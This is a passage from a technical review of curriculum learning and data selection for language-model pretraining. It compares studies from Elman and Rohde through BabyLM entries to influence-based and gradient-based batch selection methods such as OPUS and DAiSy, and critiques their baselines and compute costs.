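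Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported the opposite in 1999. Their networks learned the complex sentences without any preparation, and starting small made them worse, especially as the language became more like English. They attributed Elman's failed runs largely to the tiny random values he had used as the network's initial parameters. They had also added meaning constraints to the language, so that only some nouns could go with a given verb. A noun before a clause then helped to predict the verb after it, so networks trained on complex sentences from the beginning could learn to keep the noun in memory, which simple sentences did not train them to do.

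Part of the disagreement was therefore about whether Elman's ordinary run was a fair comparison. The same doubt applies to much of the later work.

### Eight ways to sample Wikipedia

In *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (2021), Campos trained ELMo, a 2018 language model, on Wikipedia articles. The method gives each passage a difficulty between 0 and 1 and draws each training batch at random from the passages below a threshold, which starts low and rises during training. Campos tried six measures of difficulty: the passage's length, the rarity of its words, word pairs or word triples, the depth of its grammatical structure, and the variety of its parts of speech.

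Two controls used the same sampler without an easy-to-hard order. One assigned difficulties at random, and the other made the whole corpus available from the first step. The table gives average GLUE scores after fine-tuning.

| Training | 2 million tokens | 103 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 59 | 67 |
| New sampler, whole corpus open throughout | 62 | 66 |
| New sampler, random difficulties | 61 | 65 |
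| New sampler, six difficulty measures | 61–63 | 64–66 |

The curricula beat ordinary shuffling on the small corpus, but a sampler with no order gained three of the four points. About half of the best curriculum's lead comes from one grammar-judgment task, where the ordinary model scored zero. On the larger corpus, ordinary shuffling did slightly better than everything else.

The new sampler also made the models' predictions much worse. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 36 on the larger corpus, and no curriculum got below 1,000. Campos suspects that the models overfitted to the altered mixture of text. Ordinary training goes through every passage once per epoch, whereas this sampler draws at random each time, so it can repeat some passages and miss others. On GLUE, a model with a perplexity above 1,000 still scored within a point or two of one with 36, which suggests that these scores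 are a poor measure of pretraining quality and so provide little evidence about the order of the text.

### Surprisal from a teacher

Chobey, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data*, measured difficulty by surprisal. They split the small BabyLM corpus into five parts and trained a separate "teacher" model on each. Every teacher scored the four parts it had not trained on, so that no model scored text it had memorised. A sentence's difficulty was the average of its four scores.

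Chobey and colleagues then trained a model with 125 million parameters, starting from the easiest 1% of sentences and widening the range until it covered the whole corpus. By their formula, half of the sentences were available after 0.1% of the planned steps, 63% after 1% and 79% after 10%, so the curriculum mostly held back the hardest fifth of the corpus. They chose this schedule because slower ones left Wikipedia badly underrepresented.

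The curriculum alone did worse than random order on most tests. Averaged over the 12 BLiMP categories, the curriculum model scored 63.2%, and a model trained in random order for slightly fewer steps scored 64.5%. Results were better when the curriculum model continued training on shuffled text. After 231,496 steps it averaged 67.8%, against 65.6% for a model trained on shuffled text throughout. It led in 11 of the 12 categories but was 14 points behind in the other, agreement between pronouns and nouns. On a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 60.3%, against 67.5% for the model trained only on shuffled text.

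Each of these figures comes from a single run, and scores fluctuate within a run. Between its fifth and eighth epochs, the model trained in random order gained 11 points on pronoun agreement and lost 11 on irregular word forms. Chobey and colleagues call the improvements very modest and say more runs are needed to rule out noise.

Their curriculum was also close to a plain sort by sentence length. Length and difficulty had a correlation of 0.89, and the researchers acknowledge that sorting by length would probably have given a similar order. The paper defines difficulty as the average surprisal per word, but the teachers' scores for the same sentence had an average standard deviation of 113 bits, which is far too large for a per-word average. The scores are evidently totals, which increase with sentence length.

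The team had hoped that a more childlike training order would produce a model that has difficulty with sentences where people do. They tested this on reading times for sentences such as "The little girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", which make readers slow down. Models trained with and without the curriculum underestimated the slowdown by nearly the same amount, and so did models trained on larger, less childlike datasets.

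### A better-tuned baseline

In *CLIMB*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2023) improved the ordinary model before trying any curriculum. With a small network and a small vocabulary, it scored 75.5% on BLiMP, compared with 69.8% for the best of the organisers' baselines trained on the same corpus. They then trained 27 curriculum models with the same settings. Some began with a tenth of the vocabulary and added the rest gradually. Others predicted a hidden word's class, such as noun or verb, before or alongside the word itself.

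Eight of the 27 changed only the order of the text. Two of these ordered it by source in six levels, from speech directed at children up to Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books. This order later served as a baseline for influence-based ordering. The other six ordered the text from low to high perplexity. Two of them took the perplexities from a model of word frequencies, and four switched to the language model's own perplexities, recalculated every 25,000 steps. Those four are dynamic curricula, similar to ACLM but without its profile search.

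Two of the eight orders beat the ordinary model on BLiMP, by 0.4 and 0.3 points. None of the eight beat it on GLUE and SuperGLUE or on an extra set of grammar tests. Across all 27 curricula, the best BLiMP score was 75.9%. Leaving the training text uncleaned helped more than reordering it, adding 0.9 points for the small version of the ordinary model and 2.3 for a medium one.

Difficulty rose either at a steady rate or quickly at first and then slowly. The second schedule scored higher on BLiMP for all four ways of ordering the text, with 74.8 to 75.9% against 71.9 to 73.3%. It also returns to the full mixture sooner, so the curricula did best when they differed least from ordinary training. Orders based on the model's own perplexity took longer to run, with one run taking 17 hours compared with 12.5 hours for ordering by source.

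### Does a child's own order help?

Sentence length and perplexity only approximate what a child hears at each age. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) could use the real order in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* because they took about 29 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children that records each child's age. They also built a matching set of conversations, TinyDialogues, by asking GPT-4 to write dialogues involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15.

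They trained GPT-2 models on each set from youngest to oldest, from oldest to youngest, and in random order. In every case they cut the text into four or five blocks and trained on each block ten times before moving to the next, without returning to earlier blocks. The table shows accuracy on Zorro, a grammar test like BLiMP with vocabulary suited to children, and how well the model's judgements of word similarity correlate with people's. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

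| Text | Order | Grammar | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Youngest first | 75.6 ± 1.2 | 0.20 |
| CHILDES | Oldest first | 77.6 ± 1.3 | 0.20 |
| CHILDES | Random | 76.9 ± 1.1 | 0.19 |
| TinyDialogues | Youngest first | 78.2 ± 0.1 | 0.32 |
| TinyDialogues | Oldest first | 77.7 ± 0.2 | 0.32 |
| TinyDialogues | Random | 79.5 ± 2.1 | 0.34 |

The natural order never scores best, and the differences between orders are about as large as the variation between runs. Splitting the text into blocks seems to have mattered more than the order. Ordinary training for 20 epochs on all of each set gave word-similarity scores of 0.24 and 0.42, well above every block-trained model, though the block-trained models made only ten passes. The choice of text mattered too. An ordinary model trained on 29 million words of the mixed BabyLM corpus scored 82.9% on grammar, and one trained on CHILDES scored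 78.3%.

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the utterances within each conversation, so that a question might come after its answer. On CHILDES, GPT-2's grammar score fell from 78.3 to 77.3%, and RoBERTa's from 58.4 to 56.0%. Shuffling TinyDialogues made little difference. They report that shuffling hurt word similarity more than grammar, and suggest that CHILDES is more sensitive to it because its utterances average only about four words, so most of the context lies in the neighbouring lines. Shuffled training doesn't change this kind of order, because it shuffles whole passages and keeps the sentences within them in sequence.

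Ordering by age may have a weak effect partly because speech to children changes less than one would expect. *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* (2025) reports no strong differences in syntax between age groups in CHILDES, about 90% of which comes from conversations with children aged two to five. If the text for a two-year-old and the text for a five-year-old have much the same grammar, sorting by age is hardly a curriculum. The study also tried several curricula inspired by human learning. Some helped on reading tasks, but most of the improvement came from selecting the sentences that fitted the researchers' syntactic categories and dropping the rest of the noisy corpus.

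### The BabyLM organisers' verdicts

Curriculum learning was the most popular approach in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023. Warstadt and colleagues report that 13 of the 31 teams tried it, including ACLM's designers. The teams ordered sentences by surprisal, word frequency, length or syntactic complexity, ordered whole sources by difficulty, or gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, and the organisers gave *CLIMB* an award for its compelling negative results.

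They mention one curriculum model that did well, probably Contextualizer, which won the track that allowed data other than text. Its designers trained on one source at a time and shuffled the sources every epoch, so the data didn't progress from easy to hard. They also recombined chunks of text from different contexts 40 times, which worked better than training for 40 epochs on the same samples. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether curricula help.

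For 2024, Hu, Mueller and colleagues estimated the effect of curriculum learning on the entries' scores at −3.6 (p = 0.055, just short of statistical significance). They urged entrants to look beyond data order. The estimate may reflect other choices made by the teams that used a curriculum. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues again found little benefit from orders designed by people, but judged selection based on the model's own signals much more favourably.

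The organisers do not appear to have published findings for the 2026 edition, which Yang and colleagues describe as linked to the EMNLP 2026 conference. A separate contest for Chinese finished this year. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) covers 18 teams and names a compact model trained with a curriculum as one of three approaches that stood out among the top entries. This is only a contest ranking, so it is at most a reason to run a controlled test.

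### Gains on web text

The strongest case for planned orders comes from larger models and web pages. For *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues trained over 200 models, most of them with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of text. They began with 15 measures of difficulty and kept six that overlapped little:

- compression ratio, which shows how repetitive a text is;
- lexical diversity, or how varied its vocabulary is;
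- Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula;
- length in tokens;
- fertility, the average number of tokens per word;
- perplexity, from a model based on counts of word sequences.

Sorting 10 billion tokens by any of these takes less than half an hour on one large server and costs a few dollars.

The schedules differ in how strictly they follow the scores. Full sorting orders every document by score. Paced schedules split a large pool into ten groups by difficulty, draw randomly within a group, and move from the easiest group to the hardest. Linear pacing takes the same amount from each group. Quadratic pacing takes under 1% of the training text from the easiest group and 24% from the hardest, while inverse quadratic pacing takes more from the easier groups. An interleaved schedule divides training into ten rounds of a billion tokens each and goes from easy to hard within each round.

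The table compares each result with random order. "Fewer steps" means the model needed that much less training to match the best score of the model trained in random order.

| Measure | Fully sorted | Best paced schedule | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Early lead that narrows | Linear: 39.5% fewer steps | 2.2% higher, 41.7% fewer steps |
| Lexical diversity | 1.8% higher, 17.9% fewer steps | Linear: 31.7% fewer steps | Worse during training |
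| Length | About level, 27.5% fewer steps | Quadratic: 1.1% higher, 29.8% fewer steps | 23.5% fewer steps |
| Fertility | Early lead that narrows | Linear: 99.5% of the best score in 45.3% fewer steps | Level or slightly worse |
| Reading ease | Slow start, then catches up | Quadratic: 1.6% higher | Level or slightly worse |
| Perplexity | Early lead, then a drop | Inverse quadratic | Level or slightly worse |

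Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a saving of 18 to 45% of training steps. The 45% figure is for a model that reached 99.5% of the baseline's best score, so the largest saving for a model that fully matched the baseline is about 42%.

Unlike the other orders, reading ease began behind random order and improved steadily to the end. Zhang and colleagues write that they sorted by each score in ascending order, and a high Flesch score means an easy text. Unless they reversed this measure, the model trained on the hardest pages first, which would explain the slow start and make one of their best results evidence for training from hard to easy.

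The largest gains came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. A model that trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by lexical diversity and then on 10 billion shuffled tokens finished as much as 3.5% ahead of one that trained on shuffled text throughout. Warm-ups also helped a 1-billion-parameter model by 2.1 to 3.2% and a 3-billion-parameter model by 2.0%. In the longest run, which used 100 billion tokens, the lead was about 3.1%.

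Two checks by Zhang and colleagues make their results more credible than most in this area. They ran the baseline and six of the best settings three times each, and the curricula kept their lead on average, with little overlap. They also tested whether the gain came only from filtering. Full sorting puts the hardest text at the end, so a model that peaks early has in effect skipped it. They took the text that three models had seen before their peaks, shuffled it, and trained new models on it. These did better than models trained on the full random mixture but worse than those that had seen the same text in order. Selection and order therefore each account for part of the gain.

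The tests are a weak point. Zhang and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens for a hardware check. It averaged 46.5% on the eight tests, where guessing would give about 41%, and scored below chance on three of them. If the 3.5% is a relative gain, it amounts to about 1.6 points on such an average.

The random baseline may also have been too weak. All the models trained with a fixed step size, and in *No Train No Gain* the advantage of RHO-LOSS disappeared once the ordinary run reduced its step size on a suitable schedule. In the warm-up experiment, the random model levelled off and never overtook the curriculum model's first phase, even with twice the text. Language models normally keep improving when their data doubles, so either the set-up limited this one or the tests were too coarse to detect its progress. A run with a tuned schedule would show which explanation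 is right.

### An order can change what is easy to learn

Average scores can hide a change in what is easy for a model. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained models on 96 artificial languages that share a vocabulary and differ in word order. "Ken said that John touched Lisa" becomes roughly "Ken John Lisa touch that said" in a Japanese-like language. Each language had 80,000 training sentences of three to eight words. The curriculum presented them in six stages of increasing length, and each stage mixed in 5% from every earlier one so that the models would not forget the short sentences.

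The change is clearest in the LSTMs, one of the three kinds of network trained. On test sentences of the same length as the training ones, a language's perplexity after training with the curriculum was almost unrelated to its perplexity after training in random order (the correlation was 0.04). Word orders that are common among the world's languages were slightly easier for these models without the curriculum and slightly harder with it, though neither link was statistically significant. On much longer sentences, common word orders remained easier either way.

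The curriculum did not make the models better overall. All three architectures got worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and in one case accuracy on a test of verbs fell from 77% to 63%. Perplexity rose on short sentences, while the LSTMs did better on the longest ones. This is probably because three quarters of the sentences in the last stage have eight words, the maximum length, so the models lose some of their ability to predict short ones.

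Some researchers argue that certain word orders are common because they are easier to learn, and cite language models as evidence. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that if this evidence holds only when models train on shuffled data, and children hear simpler sentences first, the match between models and real languages may have been overestimated. Alternatively, sentence length may be too crude a stand-in for what children hear.

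### Why the results differ

The quality of the baseline explains much of the difference in gains. Chobey and colleagues gained just over 2 points on BLiMP against a baseline that scored 65.6%. Diehl Martinez and colleagues gained at most 0.4 points in 27 attempts, against a baseline that scored 75.5%. A poorly tuned model is easier to improve, and Campos's control runs suggest that almost any change to its training may help somewhat.

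The benefit of ordering also depends on training length. In the fully sorted runs of Zhang and colleagues, the advantage was clearest in the first 4 billion of 10 billion tokens and then narrowed. Those runs made only one pass through the text. Judging by their published settings, the *CLIMB* models were trained for more than a hundred passes, and the winner of the first BabyLM contest made over 2,000 passes through the small corpus. After that many passes, the data order in the early ones can hardly matter. But a short-lived head start can't fully explain the results on web text, where the warm-up lead was still there at 100 billion tokens.

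Scale explains less than it seems to about whether planned orders help. Campos found gains only on the smaller corpus, and Zhang and colleagues found that gains shrank somewhat as their models grew from 500 million to 3 billion parameters. Controlled tests beyond 100 billion tokens are rare, though one with Pythia models reaches 300 billion.

The kind of corpus may matter more. The BabyLM text comes from ten very different sources, and a difficulty score tends to sort it by source. Film subtitles make up half of the sentences in the small corpus and average about six tokens each, while Wikipedia sentences average about 51. Sorting by length therefore produces a long run of subtitles followed by a long run of encyclopedia text, and each batch no longer resembles the whole corpus. Web pages are also varied, but a length or vocabulary score probably separates them less neatly into genres, and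 the interleaved and paced schedules keep more varied text available to the model.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of order by keeping the mixture of sources constant and sorting only within each source. Fan and Jaggi did roughly this with their learnability scores, and the gain was small.

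## What if examples are ranked by their effect on learning?

Surprisal measures how badly a model predicts a passage, which only indirectly indicates whether training on it would help. A more direct measure is the passage's influence, an estimate of how much one training step on it would lower the model's loss on other text.

Influence comes from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a passage is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. If η is the size of the step, training on passage z changes the loss on another passage z′ by about

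−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient for z, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products. Training on z helps with z′ if their gradients point the same way and hurts if they point in opposite directions.

Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, average this effect over the whole training corpus D:

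influence of z = ∇ℓ(z) · (average of ∇ℓ(z′) over all passages z′ in D).

A passage has high influence if its gradient resembles the average gradient of the corpus. The raw product was biased against long documents, so Schoenegger and colleagues divided each gradient by its magnitude. The score then depends only on the gradients' directions, like a cosine, and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a model has two parameters and the average gradient is (4, 3).

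| Passage | Gradient | Raw product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, ordinary passage | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| A short, unusual passage | (0, 13) | 39 | 0.60 |
| A sentence in Icelandic | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The short passage has the largest raw product only because its gradient has a large norm. Training on the Icelandic sentence moves the parameters in a direction that has no net benefit for the rest of the corpus.

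A program that seeks high surprisal would probably pick the Icelandic sentence first, while a ranking by influence puts it last. But the two measures are only weakly opposed. Schoenegger and colleagues compared their orders with an easy-to-hard sort, which ran from lowest to highest perplexity under a model of word frequencies. Orders that start with the most influential text agreed with this sort better than orders that end with that text, but by only 0.084 on a scale of rank agreement from −1 to 1.

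Dividing by the gradient's length also discards information about how much the model can still learn from an example. A cookie notice that the model already knows might have a tiny gradient such as (0.03, 0.04), but its cosine would still be 0.96, the same as the ordinary passage's.

### Sorting a small corpus by influence

Schoenegger and colleagues first trained a model in random order for ten epochs and saved a snapshot after each one. They calculated every document's influence at every snapshot, then used the scores to order the text for a new model. The order is fixed before the new model starts training, though it comes from the first model's training signals. Training the first model, computing the gradients and training the new model each take roughly ten epochs of computation, so the method needs about three times the computation of ordinary training, which they did not try to reduce.

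They built ten orders from the scores:

- Six go through the whole corpus every epoch, sorted by rising or falling influence. Some of these also shuffle documents within blocks of 1,000, or give extra weight to documents that stay influential for several epochs.
- Two split the corpus into ten parts by total influence and spend one epoch's worth of training on each part, never returning to it.
- One alternates between parts with high and low influence.
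- One drops the least influential half of the documents in each epoch and shuffles the rest, keeping the number of words the same.

For comparison they used random order, a five-stage order by source from child-directed speech to books, a sort by vocabulary variety and a sort by perplexity. They trained one model for each combination of the 14 orders, three 10-million-word datasets and two architectures (a RoBERTa with 126 million parameters and a Llama with 97 million), for a total of 84 models. The datasets were the official BabyLM corpus, a version with equal numbers of words from each of five stages, and a similar version in which every document has exactly 100 words.

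The score is the average accuracy on the BabyLM tests, including BLiMP, EWoK, entity tracking and SuperGLUE. The best gains over random order were 12.42 points for RoBERTa and 4.62 for Llama.

The 12.42 points come from the method that drops half the documents and shuffles the rest, so they are not evidence about order. Child-directed speech makes up 54% of the documents in the official corpus, but its share was over 90% in the Llama version of this method. Ranking by influence favours the most common kind of document, which here is short conversations with children. These conversations contain only 28% of the words, while books make up 6% of the documents and contain 25% of the words. When Schoenegger and colleagues made every document 100 words long, the preference reversed. The handmade order by source, which requires no gradient calculations, gained 11.77 points for RoBERTa on the same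 official corpus.

RoBERTa's random-order baseline was also weak. The table compares random order with one of the sorted orders, which runs from low to high influence and gives extra weight to lasting influence.

| Dataset | Llama, random | Llama, sorted | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official BabyLM corpus | 54.1 | 55.4 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Equal words per stage | 53.6 | 56.6 | 51.2 | 59.2 |
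| 100-word documents | 52.3 | 52.7 | 49.2 | 53.2 |

If the tests are weighted equally, guessing would score roughly 45%, so a RoBERTa that scores 46.6% has learned very little of what they measure. Sorting brought it level with Llama on the official corpus. Of the 39 RoBERTa models trained in a non-random order, 37 beat the one trained in random order, including nearly all of those with handmade orders. Since almost any change in order helped, something was most likely wrong with the random-order run.

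One candidate is the number of parameter updates. Ten million words make about 100,000 documents of 100 words, and the researchers used batches of 2,048. If each document takes one place in a batch, an epoch has about 49 updates and the whole run about 490. The official GPT-BERT baseline in the BabyLM contest had 9,914 updates.

On two of the three datasets, Llama's random-order baseline had a higher loss on held-out text at the end of training than at the beginning, which Schoenegger and colleagues take as a sign that training had diverged. Loss did not rise on the third dataset, which had 100-word documents, and the gains from the influence orders were smallest there.

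### Is it the order or the grouping?

Sorting examples from low to high influence worked better in some settings, and sorting from high to low worked better in others. If order mattered much, reversing it should usually have turned a gain into a loss.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from grouping, since sorting in either direction puts documents with similar influence in the same batch. In a mixed batch, gradients that point in different directions partly cancel out. A batch of similar documents would push the model more consistently in one direction, and the next batch would push it differently. That would fit the sorted runs' sharp spikes in training loss, which did not predict worse test scores. It would also explain why sorting by vocabulary variety did fairly well on two of the datasets.

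Their own results contain some evidence against the idea, since the method with the largest gain shuffles its documents instead of grouping them. Two documents with similar influence may also have little in common. In the two-parameter example, the gradients (−3, 4) and (3, −4) both score zero but point in opposite directions. Uniform batches may even do harm, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues suspected when full sorting by perplexity lowered their models' scores.

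Shuffling within blocks of 1,000 documents made no reliable difference, but this is little evidence for or against an effect of grouping. Each batch holds 2,048 documents, so shuffling within a smaller block leaves almost the same documents together.

A direct test would separate the effect of grouping examples by influence from the effect of ordering them. One model would train on batches sorted by influence. A second would train on the same batches in random order, to test grouping alone. A third would test order alone, using mixed batches whose average influence gradually rises. If the first two models perform equally well and both beat a model trained on randomly ordered examples, the gain comes from grouping. The experiment would need several runs per condition and a properly trained baseline. It should also include batches grouped by something unrelated to influence, such as document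 length, because a gain there too would mean that any kind of uniform batch helps.

### Choosing each batch for a target

Schoenegger and colleagues measure usefulness against the training corpus itself. Most recent work on larger models measures it against a target set, such as text resembling the tests on which developers hope the model will do well. The program also recalculates the scores during training, so this is online selection. At each step, the usefulness of a candidate x is roughly

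η (P ∇L(target)) · ∇ℓ(x),

where ∇L(target) is the gradient of the loss on the target set. P stands for the way the optimisation algorithm rescales gradients before it changes the parameters. Without P, the formula describes a plainer kind of training than developers use for language models.

The main contribution of *OPUS*, by Wang and colleagues, is to include this rescaling. They build the target set by taking questions from the validation portions of the benchmarks and finding the web documents most similar to them, until they have 30 million tokens. The model does not train on this text. Each training step then works as follows:

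1. Draw a buffer of candidate sequences, 32 or 64 in the main runs.
2. Run the model on the first 512 tokens of each candidate and on a small sample of the target set, and estimate each candidate's usefulness from the gradients.
3. Pick half of the candidates one at a time by a weighted lottery, in which a higher score gives a better chance. After each pick, lower the scores of candidates whose gradients resemble those already chosen.
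4. Train on the chosen sequences at full length.

The lottery helps because the target sample is small and its gradient is noisy. GPT-2 XL averaged 40.49 on ten tests when it always trained on the highest-scoring examples, compared with 41.75 with the lottery and 40.29 in random order.

The table gives the averages for all four settings after training on 30 billion tokens of web text. The last column shows how much random order gained from twice as much text.

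| Model and optimiser | Random order | OPUS | Gain | Gain without WSC | Gain from doubling the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 40.25 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 41.75 | 1.46 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 41.43 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 41.01 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

WSC is a version of the Winograd pronoun test with two options per question, and its scores are consistent with 104 questions. In the second row, OPUS raised the score from 36.54% to 48.08%, or from 38 correct answers to 50. Both are below the 52 expected from guessing, yet those 12 more correct answers account for most of the gain in that setting. The gain with GPT-2 Large and AdamW is larger and spread across most of the tests, which makes it the best evidence for the method. On six tests that weren't used to build the target set, GPT-2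 XL's average rose from 38.09 to 40.07, and about half of the increase came from one small diagnostic test.

### Cheaper ways to score

Gradient scores take a lot of computation because the program has to run the model forward and backward on every candidate, including the ones it rejects. A small second model can reduce this work by predicting the scores. MATES, which Yu, Das and Xiong introduced in 2024, trains such a model. At the start of each training stage, the program takes a copy of the current model, trains it for one step on a single document and measures how the loss on the target set changes. It repeats this for tens of thousands of documents. A BERT model then learns to predict the change from the text alone and scores a larger pool of documents, and the program keeps a fifth of that pool for the stage.

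*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) scores each document with a single multiplication of two lists of numbers. The first is the document's embedding, 768 numbers that represent its content, which an existing language model computes before training. The second is the scorer, a list of the same length (plus a constant). The backward pass on each batch already produces the gradients of the chosen documents, so a small extra calculation measures how useful those documents were. The program converts these measurements to ranks, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate, and uses them to refit the scorer every ten steps.

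Because scoring takes little compute, the program can be far more selective. It reads in 2 to 64 times as many tokens as the batch needs, a multiple Fan and Jaggi call the window factor, and trains on the documents with the highest scores.

The experiments used Llama-style models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. With a target set of questions and correct answers from five benchmarks, the smaller model's average on eight tests rose from 43.2% to 48.5% at the largest window, and the larger model's rose from 49.0% to 54.1%. The target questions came from the benchmarks' training portions, so the models did not see the test questions. Models whose target set was high-quality web pages also kept a lead over random order after later fine-tuning on instructions. Each setting had a single run, but the gains are far larger than those of OPUS.

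Much of this gain comes from the topic of the text. Fan and Jaggi also tried a fixed rule that ignores the model being trained and picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to the average embedding of the target set. With a window factor of 4, the 124-million-parameter model averaged 45.11% with this rule and 45.15% with DAiSy, which uses the model's gradients. DAiSy's advantage grew to about 2 points at a factor of 64. Selection mainly increased the share of science pages, which rose from 16% to 37% of the text as the window grew.

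### What does the scoring cost?

Wang and colleagues report that selecting examples with OPUS adds only 4.7% to the computation, whereas a naive version would make training more than 3.5 times slower. But when Fan and Jaggi ran OPUS on their smaller model, they found it far slower than training in random order.

| Method | GPU-hours for 33.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Random order | 28.8 |
| DAiSy | 32.6 to 43.4 |
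| MATES | 66.5 to 76.8 |
| OPUS, selecting 2,048-token sequences | about 125 |
| OPUS, selecting single documents | about 209 |

Fan and Jaggi stopped the OPUS runs early and extrapolated from the time per step.

Sequence length explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on sequences of 24,576 tokens and scored only the first 512, about 2% of each sequence. The share was 8% for GPT-2 XL, with sequences of 6,144 tokens, and 25% for the rerun, with sequences of 2,048. Many single web pages are not much longer than 512 tokens. But scoring a quarter of each sequence, for twice as many sequences as the model trains on, adds only about half a training pass, and the rerun was more than four times slower than ordinary training. The rest of the slowdown must come from the gradient calculations, whose speed depends heavily on the quality of the code, and Fan and Jaggi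 were timing a competitor to their own method.

The original version takes little compute, but it scores each sequence on only its first 2%. A sequence of 24,576 tokens is probably dozens of web pages joined end to end, so the score is a poor measure of most of the text the model then trains on.

The DAiSy figures cover only the training steps. They exclude computing embeddings for the whole corpus, though a developer can compute these once and reuse them for many runs.

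Extra computing time like this erased the advantage of an earlier generation of methods. *No Train No Gain*, which found no advantage for reducible loss in pretraining, explains how a comparison can unfairly favor a new method even when it accounts for training time. Developers usually shrink the step size during a run, and a model tends to perform best only once the step size is close to zero. Suppose a new method's schedule takes 10 hours and the ordinary run's takes 20. After 10 hours the ordinary run is still using large steps, so its score understates what ordinary training could do in that time. A fair test gives both methods the same budget, fits each schedule to it and compares only the finished models.

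Kaddour and colleagues, who wrote the paper, did this with a 120-million-parameter BERT on a single graphics processor, with three runs per setting.

| Method | GLUE, 6 hours | GLUE, 12 hours | GLUE, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Favouring high-loss examples | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| Highest reducible loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

They also repeated the 12-hour test without counting the time spent selecting examples. Selection had made training 1.7 times longer with high-loss examples and 5.3 times longer with reducible loss. Even without that delay, the selected batches were not clearly better than random ones. Reducible loss gave a slightly better loss on held-out text than random order (2.19 against 2.21) but a worse GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8).

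The 2026 comparisons only partly follow these rules. Wang and colleagues describe their runs as compute-matched, but they match the number of training tokens, not the computing time. Fan and Jaggi compare methods at equal GPU-hours. When the random-order run finished, its loss on benchmark questions was 3.52, compared with 3.63 for OPUS and 3.57 for MATES. But OPUS had completed only about 39,000 of its 256,000 planned steps, so its step size was presumably still close to its peak. An OPUS run with a schedule fitted to 28.8 hours would have done better, though it is unknown by how much. *No Train No Gain* warns about this kind of unfair comparison, which here puts the new method at a disadvantage.

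DAiSy's lead doesn't depend on this problem. With a window factor of 4, the smaller model needed 7.6 times fewer tokens to reach the random-order model's final loss on benchmark questions, and each step took only 17% longer.

### Sharper selection makes ordinary text harder to predict

Selecting training examples for a target makes the model worse at predicting everything else. The table shows this for the 720-million-parameter DAiSy model. The last column averages three tests that had no questions in the target set.

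| Window factor | Loss on ordinary web text | Five targeted tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 2.590 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 2.708 | 58.8 | 41.7 |
| 16 | 2.875 | 61.2 | 41.3 |
| 64 | 2.989 | 63.1 | 39.1 |

A loss of 2.590 is a perplexity of about 13, and 2.989 is about 20. As the window grows, the targeted tests keep improving, while the other three improve at first and then fall back almost to the random-order level. LAMBADA, one of those three, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a story. Its score dropped from 42.9% to 37.6% at the largest window, which would make sense if science pages had replaced fiction.

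Mild selection doesn't have to cause this damage. OPUS keeps half of its candidates, and it lowered GPT-2 XL's loss from 3.37 to 3.26 on held-out pages from ten subject areas. The penalty for similar gradients may also help, because it stops a batch from filling with near-copies of one kind of text.

Selection can also skew the data in unintended ways. Fan and Jaggi trained a model on web text in six languages, half of it Chinese, with a target set of exam questions balanced across the six. At a window factor of 16, about 80% of the text DAiSy chose was Chinese. The loss on exam questions kept improving in Chinese but got much worse in the other five languages.

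When text is scarce, selecting documents leads to repeating them. Fan and Jaggi limited the pool to 10 billion tokens, so that a random-order run would see each document 3.36 times on average. This repetition didn't hurt random order. But a DAiSy scorer that gave long-lasting weight to old measurements kept choosing the same relevant documents, and the model overfitted after about 20 billion tokens. A scorer that relied mostly on its last ten or so measurements worked best, and the model trained on only 43% of the pool. BabyLM models have even less text and are usually allowed ten passes over it.

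### What happens without an outside target?

The experiment most relevant to a learner like ACLM gave no clear improvement over random order. As a negative control, Fan and Jaggi replaced the benchmark questions with 976 ordinary web documents spread evenly over 16 topics, so the target set closely resembled the training text. The 124-million-parameter model averaged between 42.7% and 43.6% on the eight tests, against 43.2% for random order. It was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, even though its target rewarded this.

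The reason is that a random batch's average gradient already matches that of the whole corpus, up to noise. If the target is also a sample of that corpus, random batches already move the model in the target's direction on average. Choosing the candidates that align best with the target selects the most typical documents, so the model trains less on unusual ones, which also appear in the held-out text.

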